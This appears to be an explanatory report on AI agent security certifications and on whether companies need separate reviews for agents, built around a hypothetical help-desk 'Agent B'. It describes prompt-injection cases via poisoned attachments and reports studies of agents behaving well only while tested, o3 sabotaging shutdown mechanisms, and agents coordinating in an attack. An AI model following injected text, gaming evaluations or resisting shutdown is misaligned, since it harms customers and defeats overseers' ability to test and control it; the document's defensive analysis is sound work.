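ISO/IEC 42001 applies the same approach to AI. It requires a company to consider how its AI systems could affect people, so it can reveal harms that a security standard might miss, such as Agent B telling customers about a refund policy that doesn't exist. Linford & Co's *CSA STAR for AI & ISO/IEC 42001* points out that the standard is fairly general, and Zeltser notes that it covers the management system, not an agent's behaviour. Help Net Security's *AI went from assistant to autonomous actor and security never caught up* gives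 examples of what the standard lacks, including checks on the values an agent passes to its tools and tests of whether a group of agents stays contained.

The help-desk vendor could therefore hold a valid ISO/IEC 42001 certificate while its email tool accepts any address the model supplies. But the certificate makes it more likely that someone at the vendor is responsible for the agent and has a procedure for handling the shop's complaint.

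### STAR for AI and HITRUST

The Cloud Security Alliance's STAR for AI is based on the alliance's own list of AI controls. At Level 1, a vendor fills in the accompanying questionnaire. The vendor can also have software score its answers, which can earn it a "Valid-AI-ted" badge. The alliance's *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI* lists a "Level 1 certification" among the benefits of this option, although the option involves no outside audit.

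The software scores the vendor's written answers. When the Cloud Security Alliance (2025) announced this kind of scoring for its cloud questionnaire, it allowed members unlimited submissions and other vendors up to ten resubmissions. After a low score, a vendor may improve the control or may only describe it better.

Level 2 requires an outside audit, but how closely the audit examines AI depends on when and how the vendor qualified. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Understanding STAR for AI Level 2*, the first version of Level 2, from November 2025, combined an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate with the vendor's own questionnaire and a software score. An auditor examined the management system, but apparently nobody outside the company had to check the answers about individual AI controls.

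This changed in March with the Cloud Security Alliance's *Requirements for Bodies Providing STAR for AI Certification* (2026). Certification bodies can now assess the AI controls as an extension of an ISO/IEC 27001 or 42001 audit, using the alliance's guidance to score the maturity of each area. The alliance also offers a route through SOC 2. If the help-desk vendor has a Level 2 listing, the shop should ask which route it took and under which version.

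Linford & Co explain that the alliance's list also shows which party or parties own each control. The shop can use the list to find controls the vendor assumes the shop is running.

HITRUST adds its AI certification to one of its general ones. A vendor gets ai1 with HITRUST's e1 or i1 assessment, or ai2 with the more demanding r2. HITRUST says that assessors examine the AI-specific parts of the system, such as the model and the AI platform, as well as the ordinary infrastructure, and apply up to 44 AI security requirements. Its specification covers topics including threat modelling and red teaming. HITRUST also says that privacy, ethics and transparency need separate attention.

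For ai2, HITRUST (2024) requires an average score of at least 62 in every domain of the underlying assessment, with the AI requirements included, so a vendor can make up for a weak control with a strong one in the same domain. This is reasonable for judging a company overall, but an attacker needs to exploit only the weak one. The shop should ask for the scores on the requirements that matter for Agent B.

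It is also unclear how well the scheme suits a product like Agent B. *Building Trust in AI*, by the HITRUST assessor Tevora, says the certification was not intended for companies that only use AI internally or build workflows on other companies' models. HITRUST planned to extend coverage to such uses in 2026. Buyers should therefore check which version the assessor used, and whether the certified system is the agent or only something the agent runs on.

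In a certification letter, HITRUST says it will investigate, and may revoke an r2 certificate, if the certified company later has a breach it must report by law, significantly changes its controls, or misses an interim assessment. The condition about significant changes could be valuable for an agent that changes often, but only if someone notices the changes.

### AIUC-1 and what it tests

AIUC-1 comes closest to covering the questions a reviewer asks about an agent. AIUC launched it in 2025, and Zeltser says it is marketed as a "SOC 2 for AI agents". The July 2026 release has 51 active requirements, which cover security, safety, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and effects on society. The requirements include limiting an agent's access to data, preventing it from exposing one customer's data to another, and restricting unsafe tool calls. Outside experts must test tool calls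 at least every three months.

AIUC's *Response to Consultation* explains how this works for an agent that attempts an unauthorised refund. AIUC submitted it in July 2026 to the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world's financial system. An auditor would examine how the vendor restricts the agent's tools and the size or frequency of its transactions, as well as the records of tool calls. A tester would then try to make the agent take unauthorised actions, open restricted data and make decisions outside its role. The customer decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

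This is almost exactly what the shop wants to know about Agent B. But the shop built the refund and lookup tools itself, so the vendor's certificate may not cover them. AIUC, which sells certificates and so has little reason to exaggerate their limits, states in the same submission that a provider's certificates do not by themselves show that a customer has configured and controlled its own deployment properly.

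The vendor also has considerable freedom to set the scope. Zeltser observes that AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which agent to submit, and with which tools and data. Sensiba, an audit firm that offers AIUC-1 assessments, begins each one by defining the product or agent. If the vendor submitted a version of Agent B that only answers questions, the tests would not have covered emailing a stranger.

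Some of the controls the shop relies on are optional. AIUC describes mechanisms that let someone intervene in real time as an optional requirement, and human approval for sensitive tools as a supplementary control. It also says a vendor "may" give each agent its own verifiable identity. The shop should ask which optional requirements the vendor chose, because two certified agents could differ a lot in how easily somebody can stop them.

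AIUC-1's tests every three months are an advantage over an annual audit, though Zeltser points out that the certificate reflects only the annual audit. A reviewer should ask for the latest test results and check the model version, because a model introduced the day after a test could run for almost three months before the next one. AIUC-1 requires the vendor to run its own tests before changes that need formal approval, but the vendor decides which changes need it.

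### AIUC's commercial interest

AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance for certified agents. Zeltser cites Zack Korman's argument that this creates a conflict of interest at every step. He also compares it to credit rating agencies taking money from the companies they rated, which contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis.

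AIUC's staff also help vendors fix gaps in their policies and technology before testing the result, according to the Cloud Security Alliance. This may well produce safer agents, but it adds to the concern because AIUC is testing work it helped to do. SOC 2 has a milder version of this problem, since the vendor chooses and pays the auditor. However, the AICPA, which sets the rules, doesn't sell the reports, and state boards can discipline the accountants.

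AIUC's founders reply that the insurance business gives them a reason to be strict, because they would lose money if certified agents caused losses. This argument is more convincing if AIUC would pay a large share of each loss itself. If another insurer carried most of the risk and AIUC earned fees and commission, AIUC might make more money by certifying more agents than by being strict. Many harms also never lead to an insurance claim. For example, a customer might never find out that Agent B disclosed their address.

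AIUC discloses its interest and says certificates should inform a customer's judgement and never replace it. It also warns that relying on a few assurance providers could make many customers overconfident in the same way. These are good signs, but AIUC still has a conflict of interest.

In June 2026, the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) began letting vendors display an AIUC-1 mark on its public registry. The mark makes certified vendors easier to find, but it does not mean the alliance has checked the agents. The alliance is also a technical contributor to AIUC-1, so its support is not fully independent.

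### Guidance that certifies nothing

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is guidance that a company can follow in its own way, with no direct route to certification. The same is true of NIST's control overlays, each of which adapts selected controls from NIST's general catalogue to one kind of system. Vendors sometimes list such guidance next to their certificates as though the two were equivalent. A vendor that claims to be "NIST certified" for AI is either mistaken or referring to a certificate issued by another company.

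An overlay could still be useful to the shop as a checklist. NIST received more than 80 substantive comments in reply to its request about agents. Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026) found in *Securing AI Agent Systems* that the most common position among them was that NIST should add profiles or overlays for agents to its existing frameworks. They expect such voluntary guidance to become hard to avoid once courts, government buyers and insurers start to use it as a benchmark.

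OWASP's threat lists are not certifications either. A vendor that says it addresses the OWASP Top 10 may have tested its agent against every entry, or may only have read the list. AIUC-1 maps its requirements to OWASP's list for agents, so an AIUC-1 audit can provide evidence about some of those threats, but the certificate comes from AIUC, not OWASP.

ETSI EN 304 223 is a European standard that sets baseline security requirements for AI systems, including agents, according to a blog post by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, reprinted by New Business. The post recommends using the standard but does not mention a certificate, and it is uncertain whether any accredited body yet certifies products against it. For now, the shop should treat a claim to meet EN 304 223 as the vendor's own statement, unless the vendor can name an outside assessor and provide the assessment.

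### Which document answers which question

The shop needs to know more about Agent B than whether its vendor is certified. The next table shows where it might find the answer to each of its questions, assuming the help-desk vendor holds everything described above and Agent B is in scope.

| Question about Agent B | Best evidence | What the shop still has to check |
|---|---|---|
| Does someone approve each change to the model or instructions? | SOC 2 Type 2 report | Exceptions; whether the vendor tells the shop about changes |
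| Who at the vendor can use the email tool's credentials? | SOC 2 Type 2 report | Whether the report covers the email tool |
| Does the vendor have a process for finding and treating new security risks? | ISO/IEC 27001 certificate | The entry for prompt injection in its list of risks |
| Has the vendor considered how Agent B could harm the shop's customers? | ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | The assessment itself, if the vendor will share it |
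| How does the model developer protect the tickets it receives? | The model developer's own SOC 2 report | Whether it covers the service the vendor uses |
| Can a poisoned attachment cause a harmful email? | Red-team report, or the latest AIUC-1 test | Whether testers used attachments and the current model |
| Can Agent B open another customer's record? | No vendor document; the shop's own test of its lookup tool | Whether the limit survives later changes |
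| Do refunds stop at $50 each and 20 a day without approval? | No vendor document; the shop's own test of its refund tool | A limit for each order |
| Can someone trace a refund back to the attachment that caused it? | A log from a test run | Whether the vendor keeps the logs long enough |
| Who can stop Agent B at night? | The contract, and a drill | Whether the contact answers |
| Is the remaining risk acceptable? | None | A named manager has to decide |

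No certificate covers the two questions about records and refunds, because the shop runs those tools itself. Mistakes on these questions could also harm the shop most, and it can answer them with a few direct calls to each tool.

The shop does not need every document. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would add little if the vendor shared a detailed assessment of Agent B. A small vendor that can't afford several audits might provide better evidence, through a recent red-team report and a test account, than a large vendor with many certifications.

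### Whether certified vendors have fewer incidents

Ideally, a reviewer could compare how often similar agents go wrong with and without a given certificate. Sanmi Koyejo, who leads Stanford's Trustworthy AI Research Lab, told Help Net Security that no large studies yet compare incident rates over time between organisations that use technically specific frameworks and those that rely on broader governance. He said AIUC-1 was still in early adoption and the field was too new for a controlled comparison.

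Koyejo's lab contributed to a briefing by the AIUC-1 Consortium, which develops the AIUC-1 standard and argues that companies need more specific controls for agents. In a survey cited in the briefing, 80% of organisations reported risky behaviour by agents, such as unauthorised access, and only 21% of executives said they could see everything their agents were permitted to do. These figures suggest a problem, but they don't show that certification reduces it.

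Koyejo also cites his lab's finding that attackers who fine-tuned the models (trained them further) could get past the safeguards of Claude Haiku in 72% of cases and GPT-4o in 57%. This supports his argument that a company should not rely on the model alone, but it is less relevant to Agent B because a customer who sends a ticket can't retrain the model.

Koyejo's better argument is an analogy with multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. He says that specific, auditable controls like this one reduced breaches in a way that general commitments could not. Enforced limits on an agent's tools would probably have a similar effect. But multi-factor authentication is a single control, whereas an AIUC-1 certificate depends on dozens, and some of them may do very little. Koyejo also co-founded Virtue AI, which has published a case study on applying AI security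 controls at a financial firm. The benefits he reports for early adopters are faster purchasing, clearer audit preparation and easier deployment in regulated industries. A vendor would value all of these even if certification did not reduce incidents.

HITRUST says that 99.4% of its certified environments reported no breach over two years. This figure covers its certifications in general, not the AI one, and has no comparison group. Companies careful enough to seek certification might have had few breaches anyway. They also have some reason not to report a doubtful case, since they can lose the certificate over a reportable breach.

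Testing whether certification reduces breaches would require data on many vendors. If 1.2% of uncertified vendors suffered a breach over two years and certification halved this to 0.6%, a study would need about 3,900 vendors in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, even with certification assigned at random. Researchers could learn more quickly from smaller events, such as attempted actions that a tool refused, if vendors counted them in the same way. AIUC has suggested that financial institutions take a step in this direction by adopting a common classification for incidents and near misses.

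## Do agents need a separate review?

Even if the help-desk vendor had every certificate, somebody at the shop would still have to map Agent B's data flow, test the agent with hostile attachments and check its refund limit. The shop already has people who review software, but the field is divided over whether they should do this work in their usual process or hand it to a new process. Much of the written argument is in the replies to NIST's 2026 request for information. Those replies advise NIST on what guidance to publish, so applying them to a company's own reviews takes some inference.

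### The case that agents differ in kind

The Future of Life Institute, which works on large-scale risks from advanced AI, makes the boldest case for treating agents differently. Mallah (2026), in *NIST RFI Response*, argues on its behalf that threats to agents differ from threats to ordinary software in kind, not just in degree. He gives five reasons:

- Text can change what an agent does without any change to its code.
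- Someone who takes over an agent gains everything it can do across email, files and payments.
- Agents often hold broad credentials that never expire.
- An agent can work against its owner from the inside while taking only permitted actions.
- Agents that interact can do things that nobody designed any of them to do.

Credentials are the weakest reason for a separate review. Mallah himself calls such credentials a basic design failure, and the thieves in the Drift case could use them without misleading an agent.

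The fourth reason is harder to address in an ordinary review because it casts doubt on the reviewer's evidence. Mallah argues that a capable agent may recognise a test and behave well until it ends, so testers should also observe it covertly, for long periods and under realistic conditions. Ordinary software can also behave differently during tests, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did in emissions tests, but only if a programmer writes that behaviour in. Mallah also cites Palisade Research's finding that OpenAI's o3 sabotaged shutdown mechanisms in 79 of 100 structured tests. That result, from an older model in an artificial situation, is weak evidence of how a help-desk agent would behave. But the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also warn that agents may change their behaviour during evaluations, even though they oppose treating AI security as a separate discipline.

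Some people disagree with describing an agent as a disloyal insider. In IT Brew's *How IT pros should think of AI security risk*, Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute rejects the idea of "rogue" models and points instead to imprecise tasks and missing safeguards. This dispute matters less to a reviewer than it might seem, because customers' data can leak whether the agent is disloyal or has been given imprecise tasks and too few safeguards.

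The fifth reason is a problem for any process that approves products one at a time. Suppose the shop also has an agent that orders stock and another that writes marketing emails, and both read Agent B's notes. Each of the three agents might pass its own review, yet a false note could affect them all. Mallah warns that certifying agents individually can create a false sense of security. He gives the example of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where he says agents created a "religion" and new malware. Few companies run anything similar. A better example for a security team is probably the attack on Hugging Face, in which the agents coordinated through an unofficial message board.

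BSA, a trade group for software companies, makes a more modest case. According to Cybersecurity Dive, it told NIST that four features set agents apart: agents take real-world actions on their own, switch between tools in ways that make fixed policies hard to enforce, retain information that an attacker could poison, and behave too unpredictably for rule-based controls. The last claim goes too far. A rule like the $50 limit in the shop's refund tool works however unpredictably Agent B behaves. Rules are much less useful for deciding whether a customer deserves a particular $40 refund.

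### The case for keeping agents in the existing process

The Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, told NIST that agentic AI is "an evolution of AI, not a new paradigm", according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy. The coalition wants NIST to build on existing standards and limit new work to what is unique about agents.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners likewise say organisations should handle agents within their established security frameworks. They reason that an agent runs on ordinary software, hardware and networks, and so faces many of the same threats as any other system. As companies put AI into more of their products, the line between AI risks and other risks becomes harder to draw. A team responsible only for AI would have to draw that line, and an attacker could exploit weaknesses on both sides of it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face combined behaviour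 specific to agents with ordinary flaws in a package service and a data processor, so neither an AI specialist nor a network specialist working alone would have understood the whole attack.

*AI agents don't create new risk. They inherit it* (Cosgrove, 2026) argues that agents amplify existing risks through the access they inherit. For example, an employee may have permission to open a payroll folder she has never noticed, and an agent working through her account might find it in seconds. If access is the main problem, the people who already manage it are best placed to fix it, and a new committee would mostly hinder them. This argument fits the damaging incidents described earlier, because ordinary weaknesses contributed to them. It fits EchoLeak less well, because Copilot needed its access to work.

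TechNet, which represents technology companies, and two banking groups also asked NIST to put its agent guidance into existing publications. Their members would bear much of the cost of new requirements, so their preference is weaker evidence than the agreement of the government agencies, which have no such commercial interest.

The usual vendor questionnaire isn't enough under this position, because the agencies also recommend threat modelling with lists made for agents, red teaming, and regular outside reviews of systems with high privileges. They concede that governance designed for people doesn't always carry over to agents. The Cybersecurity Coalition wants testers to try manipulating an agent's goals and chaining its tools together, and says enterprise AI systems often fail within minutes under this kind of testing.

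### What they actually disagree about

In AI 800-5, NIST's summary of the replies, Riggs and colleagues found wide agreement that agents present novel threats and that established principles still apply after adaptation. These two points are compatible. For example, prompt injection may be new, but limiting what Agent B can read still reduces the harm it can do.

Neither finding comes from a representative survey. Respondents chose to reply, and some of them sell security products. NIST also partly invited the answer about novelty. Its *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems* acknowledges that agents share some flaws with other software, but says the request focuses on distinct risks. The number of replies is not very informative either. Cybersecurity Dive reports more than 930 comments, but Wallsten and Oh Lam describe just over 80 as substantive.

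Wallsten and Oh Lam also found that commenters treated agents as categorically different from ordinary software, but that many, including Amazon and Microsoft, still preferred extensions to NIST's existing frameworks. Even Mallah asks for extensions to these frameworks, which he considers a sound basis for access control, logging and supply chain security. He thinks they have three gaps: they assume a fixed attack surface, they don't specify whose instructions an agent should follow when those of its user, developer and platform conflict, and they don't cover what groups of agents do together.

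*Agent Security RFI*, from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), takes a similar middle position. It describes secure inputs, monitoring and access control as old concerns. The new concern is that a company has to trust an agent's judgement as well as its execution.

NIST's plans for incident response show what an extension might look like. Anthropic and Microsoft had told NIST that existing federal definitions of an incident do not fit an authorised agent that causes harm. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, NIST plans to update its general incident response guide. One part would cover security incidents involving AI, and a possible second part would cover misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. NIST also plans a separate document, but only for highly capable agents that exceed their tasks during training and evaluation.

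Some of the necessary changes are small. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that disconnecting one computer may not contain an agent that can also act through other services. An existing response plan could cover this by listing each agent's credentials and how to revoke them.

The remaining disagreement is therefore mostly about how to organise the review. A company could set up a separate AI board with its own application form and the power to refuse approval. It could add agent-specific questions and tests to the ordinary review. Or it could put every product through one tiered process that examines an agent more closely the more harm it could do.

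### Comparing the three arrangements

The entries in this table are judgements, since there is little direct evidence on how well each arrangement works.

| | Separate AI board | Added module | Stricter tiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | High, because of new staff, meetings and records | Moderate, because a specialist spends time on every agent | Low for most agents and high for a few |
| Delay | A second queue | Some extra time for every agent | Little for low-risk agents |
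| Expertise | Specialists work together | Ordinary reviewers need training or a specialist to ask | The same, but only for higher tiers |
| Findings that fall between teams | A serious risk | Less likely, because one team keeps the file | Less likely, but an agent in the wrong tier may escape close attention |

Suppose a large company receives 40 requests for agents each month, and its AI board meets twice a month. If six people spend 45 minutes on each request, every decision takes four and a half hours of staff time before any testing. If the board can consider eight requests per meeting, it will decide 16 a month, and after three months 72 will be waiting. Suppose also that 28 of the 40 agents can read only public documents and can't send or change anything. If a short form sends those 28 through a quick check, the board could handle the other 12 each month.

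In Okta's *Survey* (2026) of 150 IT and security decision-makers, 69% said security concerns were slowing their adoption of agents. Okta commissioned the study and sells identity software to such companies. The figure doesn't show how much of the delay came from reviews. CNAS warns that without mature frameworks, companies may stall because they are too cautious, or press on until they have a serious breach. A slow review board could cause both problems in the same company if cautious departments wait and others stop asking for approval.

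Small companies have less choice about whether to set up a separate review. Wallsten and Oh Lam note that compliance costs burden smaller firms more, although only one group, which represents app developers, raised the issue directly with NIST. The shop in the example may have one person responsible for security, who can add a dozen questions and a few tests to the usual review but can't form a review board alone.

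Expertise is the best argument for a separate team. An ordinary reviewer may know how to read a SOC 2 report but not how to judge whether 300 attempted attacks are enough. Even specialists lack settled methods. In its *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum asks for repeatable ways to measure reliability and resistance to prompt injection. Researchers at Princeton told NIST that critical infrastructure needs reliability of 99.9% to 99.999%. Confirming even the lower figure would take about 3,000 runs without a failure, which few companies would attempt for each agent. But a company can have a few specialists advise its ordinary reviewers without creating a separate approval process.

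Separate teams also make it easier for a problem to go unfixed. With Agent B's poisoned attachment, an AI board might find that the attachment sometimes misleads the model, but assume the ordinary reviewers have restricted the lookup tool. Those reviewers might approve the tool's access to every record because a human clerk has the same access. Each team would have done its job, but Agent B could still email one customer's record to someone else.

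This is worse when nobody is clearly responsible for the agent, because a reviewer who finds a flaw needs to know who will repair it. In a Cloud Security Alliance survey, only 15% of respondents said that at least 76% of their agents had a defined owner, though the survey doesn't measure reviews.

Mallah would base the depth of an assessment on the agent's autonomy, the scope of its authority, the harm it could cause and the environment in which it runs. He contrasts a read-only internal research assistant with a group of agents that can write to payment systems. He makes the strongest case that agents are different, but his proposal would work quite well as a set of tiers within one review process.

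Tiered reviews give a department in a hurry a reason to describe its agent as simpler than it is. Reviewers should therefore assign the tier from an export of the agent's permissions and tools, not from the description on the form. Each year, they should also check whether a few agents in the lowest tier belong there.

A separate board might still be more willing to reject an agent. Mallah wants people with no commercial interest in deployment to identify the risks. A reviewer or board that reports to a manager who has promised the agent to customers by Friday does not meet that standard. The shop could get most of this benefit by ensuring that whoever approves Agent B does not report to the head of customer service.

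For most companies, a single tiered review process seems best, with an agent module in the higher tiers. A separate team makes more sense for a company that runs many interacting agents or tests highly capable ones, because somebody has to examine the agents together. Even then, the team should share an inventory and a list of findings with the ordinary reviewers.

### What security teams say they do

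In *CISO at F500 Company on automating security operations with AI agents*, Asplund interviewed the unnamed head of security at a Fortune 500 company that uses agents to sort security alerts. Asked about agents, the security chief said, "We treat it just like any other software purchase, acquisition, or build."

Agents have changed what reviewers examine more than they have changed the review process. According to Sacra's *AI Agents Treated as Software*, a summary of the interview, both purchased and internally built agents go through the usual security, licensing and legal reviews. But reviewers look more closely at an agent's role, its permissions and the actions it can execute, because a bad prompt could set off unwanted steps in connected systems. The security chief would probably say the company has no separate review for agents, though someone else might call the extra scrutiny an agent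 module.

Widespread demand for agents is a reason to keep the review process simple. In Sacra's *CISO on Company-wide AI Agent Adoption*, the same person says that people in almost every role and part of the company now want them.

Brian Fricke, the head of security at the car retailer AutoNation, prefers to sort agents into tiers by risk, an approach he discusses in the podcast *Not All Agents Are Created Equal featuring Brian Fricke*. 7AI, which produced the podcast, sells AI agents to security teams, so it benefits if companies find a way to approve them. GitLab, whose reviewers can call in other teams about a new AI feature, falls between these two approaches.

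These accounts show that large companies can extend their existing process, but not that most do. People who discuss their methods in public may be more organised than average.

### How common agent-specific reviews are

Many surveys cover agent security, but it is hard to tell from them how often companies give agents a review designed for agents. The closest claim is in Intelligibberish's *88% of Organizations Report AI Agent Security Incidents* (2026), which says that most agents lacked security approval before deployment, but the origin of that claim is unclear. The article also says that 82% of executives are confident in their existing policies. Claw Times attributes that figure to a VentureBeat survey of 108 enterprises, but lists it alongside a separate survey of 919 executives and practitioners by Gravitee, which sells software for managing agents. The claim about approval is weak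 evidence because we don't know who answered or how the question defined "approval". Even if it is accurate, the approved agents may have had only the ordinary review.

Other surveys ask about controls or policies. TechTarget's *AI agents are running wild* cites Microsoft's finding that 47% of companies have formal security controls. A company could buy a control such as a prompt filter without reviewing any of its agents. BetaNews' *Rapid adoption of agentic AI runs ahead of security readiness* reports that 79% of organisations with no written policy on agentic AI had deployed agents. That figure excludes organisations that have a policy, and a company without one may still review each agent carefully.

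A larger survey, in Check Point's cloud security report, covered 1,042 security and IT professionals. TechInformed's *AI security plans outpace enterprise controls, report finds* says that 77% of their organisations had made at least moderate changes to their security strategy because of AI. Check Point sells security products. A change in strategy might also mean a new review process, a new product or only a change in how the strategy is presented to directors.

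The evidence that some agents are never reviewed is somewhat better. In another survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, 82% of organisations had discovered previously unknown agents in the past year, although 68% said they had high confidence in their visibility into agents. A security team can't have reviewed an agent it didn't know about, but the 82% is a share of organisations, so it doesn't measure how many agents went unreviewed. A company that had reviewed 500 agents and then discovered one it didn't know about would be included in the 82%.

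A more useful survey would ask security teams how many agents went live in the past year, how many of those were reviewed beforehand, and how many of the reviews included a test with hostile text. It would also ask whether reviewers had ever refused an agent or reduced its permissions. The Fortune 500 company could answer these questions without deciding whether its review counts as separate.
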